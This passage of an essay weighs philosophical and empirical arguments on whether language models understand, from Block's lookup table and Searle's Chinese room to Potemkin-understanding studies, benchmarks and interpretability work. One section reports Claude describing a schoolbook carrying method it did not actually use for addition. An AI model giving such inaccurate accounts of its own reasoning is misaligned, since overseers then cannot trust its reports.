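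Block's hypothetical machine would answer anything sensibly for an hour, yet he says it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it produced a clever pun, the credit would belong to the programmer who thought of it. Block concludes that no pattern of behaviour is enough for intelligence, and that how a system produces the behaviour also matters.

Block thinks a machine could be intelligent without working the way people do. He would count Martians as intelligent even if their minds worked quite differently from ours. He also says that a machine with general mechanisms for learning and solving problems would have intelligence of its own, even though people had built it. His verdict on the lookup table therefore doesn't automatically extend to a trained neural network. A later reply, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, agrees that the lookup table lacks intelligence but argues that its linguistic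 behaviour shows this, rather than its internal process.

The table could never fit in a real computer. Block roughly estimates that there are 10^15 meaningful sentences and that an hour's conversation contains 100 sentences, which makes 10^1500 possible conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. He replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is arguing against a definition of intelligence. That is a fair reply about definitions, but a machine that is only logically possible is a poor explanation of any actual success. The table would contain the solution to a live contest problem only if its programmers had foreseen the problem.

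Comparing a language model to a lookup table is more realistic for old jokes than for new problems. In 2023 ChatGPT told the same 25 jokes over and over, and their wit came from the people who first wrote them.

Block also considers a revised definition, on which intelligence means responding sensibly without a search that grows exponentially. He points out that anyone who adopts this definition concedes his main point, because it adds a condition on the internal process. Anyone who dismisses the table because of its size also concedes the point, because they infer something about how the model works inside from its success and the limits of computer memory.

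### The Chinese room

*Minds, Brains, and Programs* (Searle, 1980) describes programs that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. Such a program would answer no when asked whether the man ate the hamburger, although the answer isn't stated in the story. O'Riley's guilt is a similar inference.

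Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and English rules for matching the symbols by their shapes. People outside pass in a story and some questions. He follows the rules and passes back symbols that they read as perfect answers. He has done everything a computer running such a program would do, yet he hasn't understood a word. He argues that running a program can therefore never be enough by itself for understanding.

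The best-known objection is that Searle is only one part of a system, and that the whole system understands Chinese. He replies that he could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't know that the story was about a hamburger.

John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, defends the system in *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* (1980). He calls the man Mr. Hyde and the process he carries out Dr. Jekyll. Everyone agrees that Mr. Hyde doesn't understand Chinese, but McCarthy holds that Dr. Jekyll does, if the process meets certain other conditions for understanding. This seems a good answer to the claim that the man's ignorance settles the matter. It doesn't show that any particular process understands, because that depends on the other conditions.

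Unlike Block's machine, the room could use general rules that work on new stories instead of stored answers, so Searle's argument applies whether or not a joke or a problem is new. If someone passed in the O'Riley joke in Chinese, Searle would pass back a good explanation of the confession without knowing that it concerned money.

If Searle is right, a program with no understanding can succeed as often as a person who understands. The ratio in the weighing rule is then 1 for every test, and no joke or contest could count as evidence either way. Searle comes close to accepting this when he says that if a robot behaved just like a person, it would be rational to credit it with mental states until we learned that a formal program explained its behaviour.

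### The octopus and the Java programs

Bender and Koller (2020) argue in *Climbing towards NLU* that a model trained only to predict text cannot learn meaning, however much text it gets. They define meaning as a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is what a speaker intends to communicate with it. To understand an expression is to recover i from e. The intention usually concerns something outside language, such as a window that the speaker wants open, and the training text contains only the expressions.

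They illustrate this with two people stranded on separate islands who exchange messages through an underwater cable. An octopus taps the cable. It is very good at statistics but has never seen anything on the islands. It learns to predict one person's replies, then cuts the cable and answers in that person's place.

The octopus handles small talk well. When the other islander describes a coconut catapult she has invented, it sends "Cool idea, great job!", because similar messages used to get that reply. Then a bear chases her, and she asks how to make a weapon from some sticks. The octopus can't give her a useful answer. Bender and Koller put much the same question to GPT-2, a 2019 language model, which replied "You're not going to get away with this!"

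A current model would do far better. That counts against the prediction that such a question would expose a system trained on text, but it doesn't refute the definition of meaning. Current models have also learned from more than plain text, including images and people's ratings of their answers. Bender and Koller say that such additional information might teach a model some aspects of meaning.

They make the same argument about computer programs. They define the meaning of a Java program as the function that maps its inputs to its outputs. They argue that a model trained on all the Java code on GitHub could not learn to execute the programs if it never saw what those programs did. They concede that some of that code consists of unit tests, which pair an input with the expected output, and that a learner equipped to interpret these tests would have partial access to meaning.

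Contest training supplies plenty of this missing information through sample inputs and outputs and rewards for programs that pass tests. By Bender and Koller's standard, a model trained this way has evidence about what programs do. If it then solves new problems without running any code, as Seed 2.0 Pro did with the university contests of late 2025, it has evidently learned some of what programs mean.

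The octopus argument is a more serious objection for jokes than for programming contests, because no automatic judge can check what a speaker meant. Still, much of explaining a joke consists of relating pieces of text, such as inferring O'Riley's guilt from "Does that mean I can keep the money?" Bender and Koller allow that a model could learn something about meaning from labelled examples of such relations, but they would not accept that this training had connected the word "money" to actual money.

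### Shortcuts, mental models and written reasoning

*The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2022) cites a 2022 survey in which 51% of 480 language researchers agreed that a model trained only on text could, in principle, understand language "in some non-trivial sense". Researchers could agree with this without believing that the models of 2022 understood language.

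Mitchell and Krakauer warn mainly that models can pass tests by using shortcuts. In one test, a model reads an argument that people convicted of serious crimes should be allowed to vote, because someone who stole a car at 17 should not lose full citizenship for life. It then chooses which of two statements fits the argument: that car theft is a felony, or that it is not. The language model BERT came close to human scores on this test. Other researchers then found that words such as "not" helped predict the right answer. When they changed the test so these cues no longer worked, BERT did no better than guessing.

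Mitchell and Krakauer suspect that for very large models, any test may contain correlations too complex for people to notice. The pun templates and the wording of winning cartoon captions are simple examples. Such correlations explain success on contest problems less well. A familiar phrase in the problem statement may suggest a method, but it doesn't supply a whole program that gives the right output on every hidden test.

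Mitchell and Krakauer contrast such correlations with people's mental models, which are compact, require little data and represent causes. A person with a mental model of the courtroom can say what would have changed if O'Riley had asked about his hat. Mitchell and Krakauer leave open whether language models build anything similar. They also ask whether it would still make sense to speak of "shortcuts" if correlations alone produced abilities equivalent to human understanding, and suggest that this might be a new, nonhuman kind of understanding. *Understanding Understanding* (2024) offers a way to make these issues more precise by specifying the questions, answers and explanations that a solver has to get right, so that a solver could understand contest problems without understanding jokes.

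*Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) defends the models more directly. It argues that reasoning models really do reason when they imitate the steps people take to think through a problem, because the imitation can produce new information and allows a model to correct itself. In *LiveCodeBench Pro*, o4-mini-high found and repaired its own faulty rule, which fits this description well.

Nwadike and colleagues give a technical reason to take a model's written steps seriously. A model runs a fixed number of layers for each token, so it can't carry out a procedure of arbitrary length before producing the next token. If it writes down intermediate results, it can use them in later steps and continue for as long as the problem requires. But the researchers also want evidence that the steps are valid and determine the answer.

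That condition is easier to check for programs than for jokes. The model o4-mini-high received a failed test result, which showed that its reasoning had gone wrong. GPT-4o received no comparable sign that its explanation of the "ukulele" pun was worthless, so a model's ability to write out steps is weaker evidence of understanding for jokes than for programs.

### Correct definitions and failed applications

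People also pass exams on subjects they only half understand, but their mistakes tend to be predictable. Someone who believes that a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will give that definition and make the same mistake in every haiku they write. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that this is why a few well-chosen questions can test a person's understanding. If models misunderstand in other ways, the same questions may be a poor test of their understanding.

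To make this exact, they define an interpretation of a concept as a function f that labels every relevant piece of text 1 (valid) or 0 (invalid), and call the correct one f*. A keystone is a smallest set of texts such that any human interpretation that agrees with f* on the set agrees with it everywhere. A model has Potemkin understanding if it agrees with f* on the keystone but disagrees with it on some other text. The name refers to Potemkin villages, which were facades with nothing behind them.

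In the main example, GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme. It then completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme. When asked whether the word rhymed, it correctly answered that it didn't.

Mancoridis and colleagues had seven models define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias, and judged 94.2% of the definitions correct. They then tested whether each model could use the concepts it had defined correctly. The models failed about 40% of the time both when they had to produce an example that met certain constraints and when they had to edit one. When they had to decide whether an example fit the concept, they got about 28% of the answers wrong. The published failure rate for this task is 0.55 because the researchers doubled the error rate so that guessing would score 1.

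A post on the forum LessWrong, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, objects that students often memorise a definition they can't apply, so a definition isn't a keystone even for people. Mancoridis and colleagues partly address this by also requiring several correct classifications before they credit a model with the keystone. The models then did only a little better on further questions. The post also criticises the lack of a human comparison. That is the more damaging objection, because the theory depends on a difference between people and models, and the study measured only the models. (The post also halves all three failure rates, although only the classification rate had been doubled by the researchers.)

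Another experiment doesn't need a human comparison in the same way. Each model produced an example or non-example of a concept, then had to say in a separate conversation which it was. GPT-4o contradicted itself in about 32% of cases, DeepSeek-R1 in 2% and o3-mini in 1.5%, so this kind of incoherence was already rare in the reasoning models of early 2025.

Models did worse on a broader version of the test, in which they wrote new questions related to ones they had answered correctly, answered them, and graded the answers. The researchers had asked them to make some of the answers slightly wrong. About a third of o3-mini's grades were wrong. Mancoridis and colleagues treat this rate as a lower bound on misunderstanding, but some of the wrong grades could be slips.

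In research on puns, o3-mini could write new puns but accepted nearly all the ruined ones, which volunteers mostly rejected. *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026) compares solving problems with judging other solutions. Its 195 human participants solved 80.8% of the problems, and their lowest score for judging was 74.5%, which is 6.3 percentage points lower. The gaps for reasoning models were far larger. But the human participants did hardly better than chance at noticing that a step was missing.

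Some newer models still correct a faulty statement in their reasoning when they are supposed to judge it as written. In *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026), researchers altered definitions to make them wrong, in some cases by leaving out an essential phrase. One altered definition described a backup component without saying that it takes over when the main one fails. GPT-5.2 supplied the missing condition in its reasoning and then marked the definition correct. Claude Opus 4.6 did the same with a different definition. The researchers accept that people would also find such gaps hard to notice, so these cases are better evidence of how the error happens than of a difference between models and human readers.

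### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 recent models in November 2026 on 544 questions that most people find easy. One asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four, each with an original and three variants that have different names, order or layout. Each model attempted every question six times.

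The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. For the stricter score, a model has to answer all four questions in a family correctly on four attempts each. If it gets question j right on $c_j$ of the six attempts, its score for the family is

$$\prod_{j=1}^{4} \binom{c_j}{4} \Big/ \binom{6}{4}$$

where the fraction is part of the product. One wrong answer in six on one question cuts the score for the whole family to 5/15, or a third. By this measure the five best models averaged 86%, and the best of them, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92.4%.

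Most of the drop to 86% comes from requiring a model to get all four questions in a family right, rather than from unreliability. The five models averaged 96.9% on a single try. If a model always gave the same answer to the same question, and its failures fell at random among the families, it would get all four questions in a family right about 88% of the time, because $0.969^4 \approx 0.88$. Changing answers between attempts therefore probably lowered these models' scores by only a few points.

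People also made mistakes. Four people attempted each original question without tools, and 90.8% of their answers were correct, even after Kelly and colleagues removed the questions that fewer than three of the four solved. If people did equally well on the variants and made their mistakes independently, they would get all four right only 68% of the time, with one attempt at each. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) gave people a second try at everyday reasoning questions they had got wrong, and found only moderate consistency between their two answers. A mistake on an easy question is therefore weak evidence that a solver doesn't understand it.

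The pattern of mistakes also suggests that the models did not fail for lack of ability. A model that failed one question in a family was only slightly more likely to fail the others, but different models often failed the same question. In one family on spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models got the same question wrong and made few mistakes on the other three. Something about that question evidently misled them.

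About 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading an image, which has little to do with memorisation. In 8%, the model answered the familiar version of a question instead of the one asked, for example by giving the textbook answer to a riddle with an altered condition. A language model assigned these labels, so the figures are approximate. They still show that the error behind the false alarms on ruined puns had not disappeared by late 2026. They don't show how often the model makes this error on altered riddles, because most of the 544 questions are of other kinds.

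### What goes on inside a model

Block's argument makes evidence about a model's internal processing important, and researchers can observe some of it directly. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic examined Claude 3.5 Haiku as it completed rhyming couplets. Before the model wrote the line to follow "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", they found patterns of activity associated with the words "rabbit" and "habit". The model then wrote a line ending in "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" pattern, the line ended in "habit". When they inserted a pattern for "green", the model wrote a line that led up to "green".

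These interventions are good evidence of planning because they show that the pattern influenced the line, not just that the two occurred together. We wouldn't expect a model that chose each word only to fit the previous ones to prepare the rhyme so early.

Telling a joke also takes some preparation, because the set-up has to leave room for the punchline. But a pun requires two meanings at once, which is different from having two candidate words at once. The model needed only one of "rabbit" and "habit" to end the line, while the pun "I bought a boat because it was for sail" depends on both "sail" and "sale".

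Researchers could run a similar test on the pun on "sail" and "sale". They would need to find activity associated with "sale", although the word never appears, and check whether suppressing it made the model miss the pun. They could then replace "sail" with a random word. If the model gave the same kind of explanation even though no second meaning fitted the sentence, it would be following a template. The couplet experiment tested neither puns nor explanations, so it gives only indirect support to the idea that a model understands jokes.

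The same study also gives a reason not to take explanations at face value. When Claude added 36 and 59, one part of its processing estimated the size of the answer and another worked out the last digit. Asked how it had done the sum, Claude described the method taught in school, carrying the 1. Its answer was right, but it had not used that method. An explanation of a joke could also be correct but tell us little about how the model had recognised the joke.

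### Proofs of open problems

Unlike a contest problem, whose solution is known at least to its author, an open problem in mathematics has no known solution that could leak. In November 2026 Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, which had been open since the late 1970s, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in the blog post "I've been drinking wine in my kitchen".

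The theorem concerns two ways of combining the numbers in a square grid. For a grid with a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. Despite the similar formulas, there is a fast way to compute the determinant of a large grid, while the proofs establish that computing the permanent using only additions and multiplications takes a number of steps that grows faster than any fixed power of the grid's size. Both proofs come with versions for Lean, a program that checks each logical step, so lenient marking cannot explain the success.

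Under the weighing rule, the chance of succeeding by recalling a finished proof is zero, which rules out that form of memorisation. A more plausible alternative explanation is that the systems recombined techniques from the existing literature. The ratio could then be modest, as it is for a contest problem that rests on an old method. Mathematicians also build proofs from known techniques, and working out which ones fit together can be the hard part. Experts could assess this explanation by tracing which steps had close precedents.

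A system could also find a proof by searching, since a proof checker can reject any number of failed attempts, but the search couldn't be blind. If a proof had 100 steps and each offered only ten choices, there would be 10^100 possible proofs to try, so a system that finds a correct one must have some way to favour promising steps. Such a proof is therefore strong evidence of a capable internal process, though it doesn't show what the process is.

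Successes on famous problems also don't show how often models succeed, since most failed attempts go unreported. Kelly and colleagues mention a formal proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis in the same paper that documents models miscounting coffee mugs. A proof about matrices is also weak evidence that a model understands jokes, which require knowledge of people and double meanings that the proof doesn't use.

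None of this affects Searle's argument. Given enough time, he could follow the system's rules by hand and write out the same proof without knowing it was about matrices.
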